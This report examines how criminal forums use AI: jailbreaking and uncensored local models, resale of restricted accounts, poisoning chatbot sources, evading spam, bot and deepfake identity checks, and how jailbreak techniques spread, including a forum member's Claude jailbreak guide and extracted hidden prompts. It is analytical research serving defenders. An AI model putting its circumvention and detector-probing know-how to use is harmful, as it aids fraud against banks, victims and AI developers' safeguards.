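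These numbers show that the models are easy to get, but they are weak evidence of criminal use. The most popular model, with more than 19 million downloads, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, a general-purpose model released without moderation that many people build their own projects on. Lin and colleagues found 52 websites running on uncensored models, of which 37 offered erotic role-play and only 10 offered hacking help or malicious code.

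Evidence from the forums is thinner. Lin and colleagues searched three forums for words taken from the names of uncensored models and collected 16,106 listings. They filtered these for terms related to language models, read what was left, and found only 32 relevant listings (0.2%). This percentage doesn't measure how much forum discussion concerns uncensored models. Many of the names contain ordinary words, such as "dolphin", so most of the matches were presumably about something else. The search would also have missed a post that recommended running a model at home without naming one.

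Twenty of the 32 listings promoted applications built on uncensored models. In the other twelve, experienced members taught readers to set up their own as a substitute for paid criminal chatbots, and recommended 60 models in total. The models and the software for running them are legal and public, so these members mainly helped readers choose among thousands of options and gave some help with installation. A beginner who has read one such thread has little reason to post again, which may partly explain why there were so few of these threads.

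#### Are local models too weak?

Many forum members have argued that local models are a waste of time. Dupont and colleagues report that in June 2025, a member of a vetted Russian-language forum told the others that a model on a home computer would never have even 1% of the speed, power and depth of a commercial one. On another forum, someone wanted to train a malware-writing model on a single graphics card, and members told them the training would take months or years.

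The second objection is about training a model, which is far more demanding than running an existing one. The first is partly right. The strongest open-weight models need much more memory than a gaming computer has, so home users have to run smaller ones. Renting a server solves this, but the hosting company then knows about the customer, which gives up some of the privacy that made local models attractive. Dupont and colleagues also found members who offered to set up and host models for others, so a buyer may not need the skill or the hardware.

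As a claim about quality, "1%" was an exaggeration even in 2025, and it has become less plausible since. *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (Kommersant, 2026) reports that the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University found open-weight models comparable to closed ones on cybersecurity tasks. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, said at a conference in November 2026 that open-weight models were getting almost as good as the leading ones. It also reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. Positive Technologies and CrowdStrike both sell protection against cyberattacks, and "comparable" results could still include a large gap on the hardest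 tasks. But a model doesn't need to be nearly as good as the leading ones to write phishing emails or routine scripts.

The turn to local models and the rapid spread of Claude through the underground in 2026, reported by Hughes and colleagues, seem to conflict but are probably both real. Most programming for a criminal business is ordinary programming, which a hosted model will do without a jailbreak. Members can use Claude for that and a local model for requests that Claude would refuse or that might attract attention.

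### How the 2026 reviews compare

Sophos and ReliaQuest reviewed forums in the same year, and both found members trying to exploit existing models and resell access to them. Both also saw demand for specialists. Sophos reports that offers for them increased in January 2026, when people who usually recruited coders and social engineers began advertising for prompt engineers. It also describes a "knowledge gap", in which members ask one another for help with everything from basic set-up to criminal techniques. Jailbreaking knowledge is evidently uneven enough that some members will pay for it.

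ReliaQuest describes a move away from jailbreaking and towards whichever model has the fewest restrictions, while Sophos still covers jailbreaks prominently and says much less about uncensored models. Neither review states how many posts it covers or how they were chosen, so the two can't settle which topic is now more common. The earlier Sophos reviews did include some counts. ReliaQuest's account of the direction of change is more plausible, because Hughes and colleagues independently saw members turn to offline models when jailbreaks stopped lasting.

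ReliaQuest also found a trade in accounts with fewer restrictions, which the 2025 studies don't mention. AI developers run programmes that give these accounts to vetted security professionals for defensive work, and forum members have started looking for them. One seller raised the price from $140 to as much as $600, citing high demand, and another member claimed to have paid $500. ReliaQuest couldn't verify that the accounts were real. If they were, the weakness would be in how the developer checks applicants, and training the model to refuse more wouldn't fix it.

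ReliaQuest concludes that even imperfect safeguards are worth having because they push criminals towards weaker models. This is a good argument as long as the alternatives are much weaker. However, the developer can no longer monitor a criminal who has moved to a local model.

### What the open forums do not discuss

Academic researchers have developed much more sophisticated attacks on AI systems than role-play. For example, they use software to search for inputs that defeat a safeguard, or they corrupt a model's training data. Hughes and colleagues found no notable discussion of complex adversarial prompting among forum members, and no credible account of a member using AI to discover a new vulnerability. Members shared very few prompting strategies apart from jailbreaks, whereas hobbyists who make AI images or music refine prompts together.

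Hughes and colleagues attribute this mainly to the low level of technical skill on the forums. Another likely reason is that members don't need advanced attacks when a simpler jailbreak, a stolen account or a local model will do. Members may also be keeping advanced methods secret. The study by Dupont and colleagues describes mostly simple methods even on several vetted forums, which is some evidence against secrecy, but 163 threads are too few to rule it out.

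Marketers of spam websites, who are not hackers, are a partial exception. Hughes and colleagues saw them trying to get chatbots to recommend their brands by planting material on the sites that chatbots consult. One member claimed he owned more than 30% of the sources a chatbot used for a niche subject, although this had not yet brought him any visitors. A security researcher might call this an attack on the model's information supply, but the members treated it as a new kind of search-engine marketing. A search of the forums for security terms alone would therefore probably miss it.

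## Identifying what fraud communities know about the limits of detection

Fraudsters mostly want ordinary things from AI, such as articles, messages and faces, which models will often produce without a jailbreak. Their difficulties start when someone else's software inspects the result. A search engine may demote a page, an email provider filter out a message, or a bank reject an applicant's face. These systems check for different signs, so a fraudster who can get past one may know nothing useful about the others.

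### Detectors of AI-written text

A text detector estimates how likely it is that a machine wrote a passage, using features such as how predictable each word is from the words before it. On the forums, search spammers have the most reason to care about detection. They fill websites with articles, push the sites up Google's rankings and earn money from advertising. Hughes and colleagues found a burst of threads about AI-content detection in the months after ChatGPT's release. A smaller discussion of how AI text affects rankings had begun earlier.

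Members share this knowledge as free advice, and much of it is guesswork. In spring 2024, one member asked how anyone was still growing a site made entirely of AI text after a Google update that March. Another replied that he used AI for only part of each article. He wasn't sure how safe this was, but said Google hadn't penalised him yet.

That is weak evidence, because a page can lose its ranking for many reasons. A year later, a member noticed that some AI-built websites ranked badly because search engines had trouble processing the pages' code. A spammer who blamed a text detector for the same drop would rewrite his articles without learning the real cause. Outsiders reading a confident post about what Google detects should ask how the poster ruled out other explanations.

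### Spam and bot filters

Filters for spam and bots rely heavily on repetition. If a fraudster sends ten thousand messages that differ only in the name and the amount of money, a filter that recognises the template can block them all. A language model can word every message differently, leaving no shared template to recognise. The filter then has to use other signs, such as the sending server, the links in the message, or the timing.

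The forum evidence is strongest for bot detection. Hughes and colleagues found that bot operators, romance fraudsters and search spammers had adopted AI to hide signs of automation. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, a summary of the same research, counts this among the most successful uses of AI on the forums. However, nobody measured how many AI-run accounts survived compared with older bots. Making automated activity look human was already a core skill before ChatGPT, and it still takes a lot of manual work.

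Members mostly pass on this skill as advice. Courses exist, but one member called many of them outdated or overpriced. Other members asked for bots that browse more like humans, but no local market developed to supply them because legitimate companies' AI agents could already do much of this.

From January 2026, forum members talked much more about phone farms, which are collections of real phones used to run many accounts. Platforms restrict accounts by device, and better writing can't bypass those restrictions. The growing interest in phones suggests that these members understand quite well which check is stopping them.

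Email spammers can also buy tools that use AI to vary messages so that spam filters miss them. Group-IB's *Weaponized AI* identifies at least three and gives a price range of $50 to $1,000 for tools of this kind. One seller advertised a fully autonomous system that could check in real time whether messages were reaching inboxes. Group-IB shows an early test version of the interface, so the product probably existed in some form, but the claim that it was fully autonomous comes from the seller.

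For antivirus software, by contrast, Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of AI making malware harder to detect, despite some heated discussions. When one member posted a tutorial on using a chatbot to get malware past a common antivirus program, another replied that if he were a threat analyst he would be celebrating. The espionage group in Anthropic's records was far more advanced than this. Its AI agents kept rebuilding malware until security products no longer detected it.

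### Image watermarks

In the first half of 2026, Hughes and colleagues saw an increase in AI-specific requests and services, such as removing the watermarks that mainstream models put on images. This is good evidence that some members want watermarks removed, but they give no count, price or success rate, so it does little to show that anyone can remove them reliably.

The kind of mark the customers meant also matters. Anyone can see whether a visible logo is gone, but a buyer needs access to the right detector to check whether a hidden pattern was removed. If the buyer doesn't have one, a dishonest seller could return the picture unchanged and collect the fee.

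Someone who runs an open-weight image model may not need such a service, since they can often switch the watermark off. A bank or newspaper therefore shouldn't treat a missing watermark as a sign that a picture is real.

### Identity checks

Banks, lenders and cryptocurrency exchanges have to confirm who their customers are, a duty known as "know your customer" (KYC). Online applicants usually photograph an identity document, then take a selfie or short video. Software examines the document, compares the two faces, and runs a liveness check to test whether a real person is in front of the camera.

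Deepfakes, which are AI-made imitations of a person's face or voice, are only one way to attack such a check. CyberSec24's *Deepfake ID Checks Surge as Driver’s Licenses Are Targeted* (2026) describes criminals who feed prepared video into the system in place of the live camera, and others who replay genuine recordings stolen from the victim. A deepfake detector is of little use against a genuine recording because the face in it is real, so the system has to detect that the recording isn't live.

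#### What the open forums show

Much of the forums' speculation about deepfakes in commercial fraud is a response to news stories, but romance fraudsters have more practical experience. Hughes and colleagues found that these fraudsters commonly discuss how to get past ID verification on large social networks when setting up fake profiles.

One member, who sold sexual content under an invented identity, claimed in early 2025 that he could clone a voice in real time, produce photos as proof of identity and, in a few cases, hold a live deepfake video call. His customers asked for this proof, so even if his claim was true, he had learned how to convince people, not how to pass a bank's identity check. A $25 million theft cited in many reports on deepfakes also doesn't show that criminals can pass such a check, because they used a fake video conference to deceive an employee.

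#### What vendors found for sale

Security companies give a different picture. TrendAI's *Back to the Hype* (2024) described the first proper criminal deepfake services, which charged from about $10 for an image to $500 for a minute of video. Some sellers offered to turn a stolen identity document into a picture of a person holding it, and a few guaranteed success at specific cryptocurrency exchanges.

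By 2025, Group-IB was reporting prices of $10 to $50 for ready-made deepfake photos or videos, and $1,000 to $10,000 for tools that swap faces during a live call. The live tools went mostly to large scam operations. One seller's Telegram channel had more than 11,000 subscribers, though some may have been only curious, and others were presumably researchers or police.

Group-IB also searched for posts that mentioned both "deepfake" and "KYC", and counted the usernames behind them as a rough measure of the number of services:

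| Year | Usernames |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 |
| 2023 | 15 |
| 2024 | 50 |
| 2025, to September | 53 |
| 2025, projected to December | 76 |

The jump in 2024 is large enough to be believable, but the 52% growth that Group-IB reports for 2025 depends on the projection. The count may also include people asking for or discussing a service, since the search matched words rather than offers.

These figures don't contradict the open-forum study. A random sample of a few hundred threads could easily miss fifty usernames from one year, and a $10,000 tool for scam companies has few potential buyers among people trying to earn a few hundred dollars a week. Most likely, a small specialist trade exists and most forum members know about it from the news. Neither the figures nor the study shows how often the fakes work.

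Prices and growth rates don't help much with that question. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Web fraud enters a new age* that sellers ask as little as $200 for complete synthetic identities said to pass KYC checks. Group-IB found synthetic identity kits for as little as $5, so the products are probably quite different. According to CyberSec24, the identity company Entrust detected 165% more deepfakes than in the previous year. Biometric Update cites another vendor, Shufti, for a 600% surge in deepfake fraud. As with Anthropic's banned accounts, both figures can rise because detection improved, and they leave out every fake that got through. If fraudsters became much better at evasion, the number of detections could fall.

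#### What official bodies report

Official reports contain better evidence that some fakes succeed. *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, a 2025 report from FATF, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, draws on cases from national authorities. In one country, criminals combined details from stolen documents with their own to create hybrid identities, which they used to open bank accounts and get past facial recognition. In another, investment fraudsters used deepfakes to verify the cryptocurrency wallets that received the money. They bought the software from a foreign supplier, which supports the vendors' account of a trade in such tools.

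FATF doesn't name the countries or say how many cases there were, so we can't calculate a success rate from its report. FATF also says that anyone with a smartphone can make a convincing deepfake within minutes. That may be true of a still picture, but it is hard to reconcile with the prices scam companies pay for live video.

SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) describes a Spanish case from August 2026 in which police arrested a man who had allegedly tried 38 times to impersonate 30 people. He wanted digital certificates, which carry legal weight as electronic signatures, from a company that verified applicants by live video. His face-swapping software failed briefly, exposing his real face to the camera. Europa Press' *Detenido al fallar la máscara facial de IA* (2026) places the arrest in Murcia and describes him as a specialist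 in getting round such controls. These are allegations, and SC Media doesn't report how many attempts succeeded or where he learned the method.

The United Nations has mostly documented what sellers offer fraudsters. *Asian scam operations worth €35 billion spreading across the world, UN warns* (Blackburn, 2025) covers a UN report that lists deepfake technology among the developments behind the growth of crime-as-a-service in the region. The Record describes UN findings that sellers offer stolen personal information, which criminals can use to get round KYC checks, and biometric data, which they can use for deepfake scams. The buyers can afford these products, since scams cost victims in East and Southeast Asia an estimated $18 billion to $37 billion in 2023 (UNODC, 2024). Most of that money came from deceiving people, and the estimate doesn't show how much depended on beating an identity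 check.

### Monitoring by AI developers

Users can't see a developer monitoring their accounts, so forum members know little about this safeguard except that it exists. In 2024, TrendAI found that criminals were wary of using ChatGPT directly because they feared exposure, and that sellers had begun to offer anonymous connections to it. These connections hide the customer's identity, but the developer still sees the requests and can close the seller's account.

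Hughes and colleagues found an active trade in resold chatbot accounts. They also found members asking for help evading chatbot bans, much as members used to ask about social media bans. Fake offers of access to Claude increased noticeably in 2026. Members who buy replacement accounts evidently know that bans happen, but there is little sign that they know what triggers them, and their beliefs about monitoring are mostly rumour.

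### Learning by trial

A fraudster can learn a detector's limits by trial and error, without a forum or any understanding of how the detector works. He can submit something, keep the method if the system accepts it, and change one thing and try again if the system blocks it. Similarly, one forum member recommended testing a bot set-up on a few disposable accounts before risking the main ones.

How quickly this works depends on the feedback. The delays below are rough:

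| System | What the fraudster sees | Typical delay | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Approval or rejection | Minutes | A blurred photo, or a document already reported stolen |
| Spam filter | Where a test message lands | Minutes | The sender's poor reputation |
| Search ranking | More or fewer visitors | Weeks | Thin content, or readers using AI summaries instead |
| AI developer's monitoring | A closed account, or nothing | Days or weeks | A stolen payment card |

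Identity checks give fraudsters unusually good feedback, and repeated attempts can get past even a strong check. Suppose a check stops 95% of fakes and each attempt has the same independent chance of passing. Someone who tries 38 times, as the man in Murcia allegedly did, would have an 86% chance of getting through at least once. He would also improve his method as he went.

Real attempts are not independent, so the defender can look for links between them. If the system detects that 20 applicants used the same phone, it can block them all, however convincing the faces are. It can also limit retries and avoid explaining why it rejected someone. But these measures also make things harder for honest customers, such as someone with a bad camera who wants to know what went wrong.

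Group-IB counted 8,065 attempts to pass a client lender's checks with deepfake photos and identified 88 devices behind them, or about 92 attempts per device. It introduced new detection rules at the end of November 2024. The number of newly detected devices fell from 64 that month to 2 in December and stayed low apart from some spikes in early 2025.

Group-IB treats this as lasting success, but its figures are less clear. It recorded 1,618 attempts in the last four months of 2024, about 400 a month. In 2025 the rate was between 800 and 1,000 a month, depending on whether the total of 8,065 includes the 2024 attempts, which is unclear from Group-IB's dates. So monthly attempts roughly doubled while the number of new devices fell. Better detection may account for some of the rise, but it looks as though a smaller group kept trying. Any fraudsters who learned to avoid the new rules entirely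 would not appear in either count.

The best record of this kind of learning is in a bank's own logs, which forum researchers don't see.

### Why a published error rate can help both sides

A detector can miss fakes and can also flag genuine people. Suppose 100,000 people apply to a bank and 100 of them are fakes. A detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine applicants will catch 90 fakes and flag 999 genuine applicants. Only about one in twelve flagged applicants is a fake, and the bank needs to know this before it decides how many staff should review the flags.

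The ten fakes that got through are harder for the bank to count, since it may not discover them until a loan goes unpaid, while the fraudsters who sent them know at once. A published miss rate therefore gives the bank information that fraudsters can partly get by submitting fakes. It also lets banks compare products before buying and gives vendors a reason to improve.

Publishing an overall rate also helps fraudsters somewhat. If they know which detector each bank uses, they can pick the weakest and estimate how many attempts they will need. The rate doesn't help them much beyond that. A breakdown by type of fake is more useful to them because it saves a lot of trial and error, but banks need the same breakdown to decide where to add a second check. Deciding how much of the breakdown to publish is therefore harder than deciding whether to publish a rate at all.

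The figure also needs a date and a description of the fakes tested. FATF warns that detection techniques can quickly become obsolete. A bank that relies on a two-year-old miss rate may be worse off than one that knows it has no reliable figure.

FATF also warns that criminals could use AI to study official guidance and avoid the warning signs it lists, though it doesn't claim that investigators have seen this happen. Some of the signs FATF lists, such as customers withdrawing money immediately after a deposit or several customers sharing one device, would be hard to avoid even for a criminal who had read the list. A fraudster can leave stolen money in an account for a month to look normal, but during that month the victim could report the theft and the bank could freeze the account.

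## Tracing where the knowledge comes from and how it is passed on

Forum members rarely say where they learned about AI, so most of what they know is harder to trace than the knowledge of a fraudster who studies official guidance to avoid its warning signs. Where they learned it matters to a researcher deciding whether to publish a jailbreak. Publishing could give members something new if they mostly learn from papers, but one more paper may change little if they mostly copy jailbreaks that hobbyists have already posted.

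### How an analyst establishes a source

The most direct evidence is a link to a paper, because a member who posts one must at least know the paper exists. Without a link, an analyst can compare dates, wording and credited names.

Dates can rule out a source more reliably than they can confirm one. A forum member can't have learned something from a paper that nobody had seen yet. But researchers publish so many papers on jailbreaking that almost any forum post will come a few weeks after one of them, whether or not the member read that paper.

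Analysts also need accurate dates to tell whether a forum member could have copied a technique from a published paper. In July 2026, the security company Cato Networks reported on a Russian-speaking forum member who called himself Trim. The company's report, *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026), dates his first post to 13 March. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026), published the same day, gives 31 March, probably because someone swapped the digits. *Кому Claude, а кому — соучастник* (Antipov, 2026), published three days later, repeats the 13 March date, but it retells Cato's report and so doesn't independently confirm it. If a paper with similar techniques had come out on 20 March, Trim could have copied it for his first post only if the later date were correct. To be sure of the date, an analyst would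 need the timestamp on the forum itself.

Shared wording can connect two texts if it is unusual. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) examined 212 AI applications from 2023 that could produce malicious code, phishing emails or scam websites. The hidden instructions of one paid service resembled a jailbreak on a public hobbyist website, and the seller's username echoed a phrase from that jailbreak. Either match alone could be a coincidence, but together they make copying likely.

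Lin and colleagues also compared the most characteristic words in the applications' jailbreaks with those in 744 public ones. Words such as "ChatGPT" and "unethical" appeared in both. These shared words are much weaker evidence, because almost anyone writing a jailbreak for ChatGPT would use them. Even a close match doesn't show who copied whom, or whether both writers copied a third text, so the analyst still needs dates.

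Credited names can help too, but members sometimes take credit for other people's work, and accounts change hands. Maor attributes Trim's posts in March and June to one person. The shared name makes that likely, although someone who had bought the account could have posted under the same name.

### Academic papers

Dupont and colleagues found the clearest case of a paper reaching a forum. On 9 July 2025, a member of a vetted Russian-language forum posted the title of a paper on a new jailbreaking method, with a link. The paper had gone online weeks earlier, in June. The post as quoted contains nothing else, so it is unclear whether the member had read the paper, tried the method or thought it useful.

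Other posts shared papers, and some members considered how the methods might apply to crime, but Dupont and colleagues don't say how many. They describe this as one of several kinds of conversation about jailbreaking, along with general advice, ready-made prompts and comparisons of models.

Most papers are free online and easy to share, but they are harder to use because the reader has to understand the method, adapt it to current models and find a criminal purpose for it. Hughes and colleagues argue that experiments by skilled researchers in well-equipped labs are a poor guide to what people on forums will adopt. Even if a method is an excellent research result, it may be useless to someone who wants one phishing email if it takes thousands of automated attempts.

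### Public hobbyists

Many people jailbreak models for fun, out of curiosity, or to get fiction that a model would refuse to write, and they often post what they find. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* covers work by Open Measures, a service that tracks fringe communities online. Open Measures researcher Ryan Aliapoulios said people discover techniques on the anonymous message board 4chan, develop them together on the chat platform Discord and sell on Telegram. He also described X as a gateway to the other platforms, but said this was more his interpretation than a finding from data.

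The line between hobby and crime is often unclear, since someone can break an AI company's rules without breaking the law. The same problem affects the *Malla* study, in which only 14 of the 212 applications were services advertised on criminal markets and forums. The other 198 were public projects on Poe and FlowGPT, two ordinary websites where people build and share chatbots. Lin and colleagues started with projects whose descriptions a program had flagged as inappropriate, then counted any that gave at least one usable answer to a harmful request. Some of the makers may have only wanted a chatbot without rules.

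The public projects may well have come first. The earliest one that Lin and colleagues could date appeared on 27 February 2023, and the first criminal listing appeared on 12 April. Poe doesn't show when people created their projects, so some could be older. The forums also kept using public material. SC Media reported in 2024 that criminals were still sharing a famous public jailbreak more than a year after it began circulating.

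Some sellers have admitted how little they added. Hughes and colleagues quote people who said they had developed a well-known criminal chatbot, and that anyone could get the same or better results from ChatGPT with a well-known jailbreak. They had a reason to play down their product, since the publicity was hurting them, but the forum's sceptics had already reached the same conclusion.

### News, security companies and bounties

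Forum members also learn about AI crime from the news. In January 2025, one member quoted by Dupont and colleagues asked whether a widely reported criminal chatbot existed, because he couldn't find it. Another replied that, as far as he understood, it was a jailbroken version of ChatGPT that customers reached through a messaging bot. Press coverage can therefore prompt some of the forum discussion that later coverage reports. Hughes and colleagues also found forums with chatbots that write posts from news feeds, so a story can appear on a forum without any member having read it.

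Security companies also publish their own techniques. Cato Networks' *The Rise of the Zero-Knowledge Threat Actor* (2025) announced a jailbreak the company had discovered. Companies republish what they find on forums as well. SC Media describes a 2024 blog post by Abnormal Security, an email security company, that presented five jailbreaks criminals were using. Criminals probably learned little from the post, but it brought the jailbreaks to readers who would never have visited a crime forum.

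Trim's techniques spread in a similar way, from a Russian-language forum to a company's English-language report, and within three days to Russian-language news. An analyst who later finds them on another forum can't assume the member who posted them saw Trim's original.

Academics have done this too. Lin and colleagues released the 182 jailbreaks they had collected so that developers could improve their filters. The release made public 52 jailbreaks that the makers of the applications had kept hidden until the researchers extracted them. All of the jailbreaks targeted models from 2023, so they are probably of little use now.

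A bounty is a reward for reporting a weakness. People who read the announcement learn what the target is and how much a weakness is worth, but usually not a method for attacking it. For example, *This security company is offering $10,000* (Cawley, 2026) reported in November 2026 on a bounty for breaking a product that protects AI agents. Developers have not always wanted to pay for jailbreaks, and OpenAI explicitly excluded them from the bounty programme it launched in April 2023.

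Forum members notice bounties but don't always remember them accurately. The member who cited a large reward for a Claude jailbreak then wondered whether it had actually been for prompt injection. He had learned from the bounty that a weakness in Claude would be valuable, but not how to find one. A reward that large may also persuade someone to report a jailbreak instead of selling it.

### Members' own experiments

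Some members test models themselves. Trim's first post described six ways to get around Claude Opus's safeguards, and he said his income depended on them. This suggests he used them regularly, although a newcomer trying to impress the forum might have said the same. Maor doesn't say where the techniques came from. At least some belong to types that were publicly known by 2023, so Trim may have refined existing ideas.

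Researchers who study how innovations spread call this re-invention, which means changing an innovation while adopting it. Dupont and colleagues saw more potential for it in fraud than in writing malware. For example, members discussed using chatbots to rehearse manipulating a particular company's staff and to suggest arguments to call-centre scammers during a call.

It is difficult to prove that an experiment was original. An analyst can show that the collected posts contain no earlier match, but the idea could have come from a closed forum, a deleted post or a private conversation.

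### Diffusion theory

Diffusion theory, which the American sociologist Everett Rogers developed in the early 1960s, explains how an innovation spreads through a group over time. Dupont and colleagues used it to study AI on crime forums. In this theory, a person goes through five stages in deciding whether to adopt something. The stages are also a useful way to sort evidence about a jailbreak:

| Stage | What the forum member does | What an analyst might find |
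|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Learns that the jailbreak exists | A link to a paper or news story |
| Persuasion | Forms an opinion of it, often with others | Replies about whether it would work |
| Decision | Tries it, then adopts or rejects it | A report of a test |
| Implementation | Uses it for a real purpose | Matching activity in a developer's account records |
| Confirmation | Keeps it, adapts it or gives it up | New versions, or complaints that it has stopped working |

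Rogers also divided people into five groups by how early they adopt. In a forum of 1,000 members, 25 would be innovators, who enjoy trying untested ideas. The next 135 would be early adopters, whose opinions other members respect. An early majority of 340 would follow, then a late majority of 340 who want more evidence or feel pressure from others. The last 160 would be laggards, who distrust anything that disturbs their routine. Plotted over time, the total number of adopters forms an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

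These shares come from cutting a bell curve at fixed distances from the average adoption time. They are a convention for describing people who adopt, and they don't predict that every member will eventually adopt.

#### What the theory predicts when trust is low

According to Rogers, people adopt an innovation sooner if its advantage is clear, it suits their needs and values, it is simple, they can try it first, and they can see other people's results. A free jailbreak does well on most of these points. A member can paste it into a model and see within a minute whether the model answers, without trusting the person who posted it. A paid criminal chatbot does worse, because the buyer usually has to send money to a stranger before trying it.

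The theory therefore predicts that free jailbreaks will spread even among people who distrust one another, and that paid tools will spread more slowly. Hughes and colleagues found that members turned from purpose-built criminal chatbots to jailbreaking mainstream models, which fits this prediction. The evidence from Dupont and colleagues is less clear, because criminal tools took up almost as much of the discussion as criminal use of mainstream AI, although some of the discussion of criminal tools was sellers' advertising.

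Much of the early research on diffusion was about farming and public health, where officials wanted people to adopt new things. Criminals, unlike farmers, have to worry that the person recommending something new is an undercover police officer. Dupont and colleagues suggest adding "change retardants" to the theory, meaning anything that discourages or delays adoption, such as contradictory advice, rumours that an expert can't be trusted, fear of arrest and well-publicised failures.

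They concluded that criminal use of AI was still at a stage of experimental curiosity in the first half of 2025, with expertise limited to a small core of innovators. They based this partly on how little relevant discussion they found in a collection of 692,333 posts. This is weak evidence, partly because their exclusion rules had removed a good deal of discussion about AI. The larger problem is that Rogers's curve shows how many people have adopted something, while a forum archive shows what people say. Members may stop discussing a topic because they have already learned what they needed, as may have happened with AI-written spam articles. A topic that few members discuss could therefore be near the beginning of the curve or near the end.

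### Learning in order to belong

Social learning theory, an older explanation from criminology, holds that people take up crime by spending time with others who approve of it and by imitating them. Dupont and colleagues accept that this helps explain why someone becomes a criminal, but they think it explains too little about how new techniques spread.

Hughes and colleagues give more weight to the social side of hacking forums. They found that newcomers value the friendships and shared identity as much as the skills. Members objected to replies written by chatbots, and one said they visited the forum for human interaction. Many long threads about criminal chatbots contained little practical advice. In them, people speculated about the future, asked for free access and showed one another that a chatbot would discuss forbidden subjects. Hughes and colleagues compare this to newcomers installing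 an operating system popular with hackers, which makes them feel part of the community without helping them commit a crime.

An analyst using diffusion theory would read fifty replies to a jailbreak as a sign that members are moving towards using it, but on the social account they may simply be enjoying the subject together. The accounts also differ on how methods spread from published papers. If usefulness is what matters, a good method should spread on its merits, but if belonging matters as much, it may not spread until a respected member explains it in terms that others recognise.

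Some events fit both accounts. In March 2025, members of an elite forum asked for a section devoted to AI. One complained that they were falling behind, and the forum agreed to create the section. It would help members exchange techniques and give people who cared about AI a place to meet and gain a reputation.

The social account probably better explains the behavior of newcomers, who have the most to gain from being accepted. Diffusion theory seems more useful for explaining the behavior of people who already make a living from fraud and mainly want to know whether a method works. Because one thread can contain both groups, an analyst who treats every participant as a potential user will overestimate how far a technique has spread.

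### From free post to subscription

A jailbreak is only text, so the first person who buys one can give it to everyone else. Sellers can avoid this with a wrapper, which hides the text from customers. If the jailbreak stops working, the seller can replace it, which gives customers a reason to keep paying.

The 14 criminal services in the *Malla* study show several ways of charging, from the spring and summer of 2023:

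| How customers paid | Number of services | Price |
|---|---|---|
| A forum's own tokens | 2 | 10 tokens |
| One payment | 2 | $10 and $150 |
| Monthly subscription | 8 | From about $65 to $199 |
| By number of messages | 2 | $0.78 for 50 messages, or $10 for 100 |

The two earliest services, from April 2023, charged tokens and relied on jailbreak prompts. Most of the subscriptions appeared in July and August. That is consistent with sellers moving from cheap prompts to regular payments. However, 14 services are too few to establish a pattern, and one of the cheapest appeared in August.

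Lin and colleagues tested nine of the services and found no clear relationship between price and quality. One that cost $120 a month did worse than another that cost $10 in total. Customers were apparently paying for convenience or for the seller's claims.

WormGPT's two cryptocurrency addresses received 84 payments worth $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023. Lin and colleagues also paid for WormGPT but never received access, so the payments are evidence of demand but don't show that buyers used the product.

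Wrappers also make a technique harder to trace. Lin and colleagues looked for the underlying models in the services' source code and network traffic. For three services, they trained a classifier to recognise which of six models had written an answer. In tests, its precision and recall were both 87%. It would have mislabelled any model outside those six, but its results agreed with the sellers' descriptions and the other technical clues.

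Hiding the jailbreak didn't protect it very well. Of the 198 public projects, 55 concealed their instructions, and Lin and colleagues extracted them from 54 of those. The sellers also depended on companies they didn't control. Three of the nine services stopped working after OpenAI retired the older models behind them in January 2024.

#### Trim's free guide and his product

Trim is a more recent example of the same progression. On 13 March 2026, he introduced himself to the forum with a detailed free guide to his six techniques. He said he was new and wanted to earn trust by offering something valuable. According to Maor, another member soon replied with technical details that supported his claims.

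On 21 June, 100 days later, Trim announced an automated service that searched websites for security weaknesses. It combined AI models with 14 conventional scanning tools. He offered free access to the first 50 testers and looked for partners who could help him make money from it.

Trim's guide also served as advertising. Sellers on a low-trust forum need a reputation, and Trim tried to build one by giving away a technique before asking anyone to try a product. Diffusion theory and the social account both help explain why this might work, because members could test the free techniques themselves and Trim gained status by sharing them.

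It is less clear how much of the product came from the guide. Maor says Trim built it directly on the techniques from March. But Trim said he adapted the product's instructions for Claude from a system prompt that had leaked from Fable 5, another Anthropic model. A system prompt is the background instructions a model receives before the user writes anything. If Trim was telling the truth, at least one important part of the product came from a leak. The conventional tools may also have done much of the scanning.

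Maor thinks the leak is extremely important because an attacker who can read a model's rules knows exactly what to work around. That probably overstates its importance, because a system prompt is only one layer of protection, and reading it doesn't disable the model's trained refusals or the developer's classifiers.

Trim's case shows that one person could go from a free guide to a working sales pitch in about three months. But one case can't support Maor's claim that the entire criminal underground is beginning to follow Trim's path as a blueprint. Trim announced a product, but Maor's account doesn't identify a paying customer, and Hughes and colleagues saw many people in 2026 finish AI projects that they couldn't make money from.

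### How much published research feeds crime

The link to the paper, shared in July 2025, shows that academic work can reach a vetted criminal forum quickly, but not that anyone used the method. In Rogers's stages, it is evidence of knowledge, and a researcher would need much more to show implementation.

OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) contains an example of stronger evidence. OpenAI banned accounts that had tried to use ChatGPT to develop malware, and linked them to Russian-speaking criminal groups because the users had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for those groups. The account records and the posts supported each other. To trace such activity to a paper, an investigator would also have to find the paper's distinctive method in the users' requests.

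Searching for the results of a technique is less reliable. Lin and colleagues searched VirusTotal, a large database of suspicious files, for malware they had generated with the criminal services, and found none of it. They also compared the services' phishing emails and websites with 71 real emails and 36,343 real webpages, and found no close matches. Criminals could still have used the services extensively without leaving a match, because AI models rarely produce exactly the same program twice and 71 emails is a small sample.

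Research probably has some influence, since new technical methods rarely start in the criminal underground and at least a few members read academic work. But most members had easier options, such as hobbyists' jailbreaks and uncensored models, so they had little need for difficult papers.

Counting links to papers could overstate or understate how much these communities use them. Some members will share a paper that nobody uses. Others may use a paper without mentioning it, or copy a simplified version from a hobbyist who didn't mention it either.

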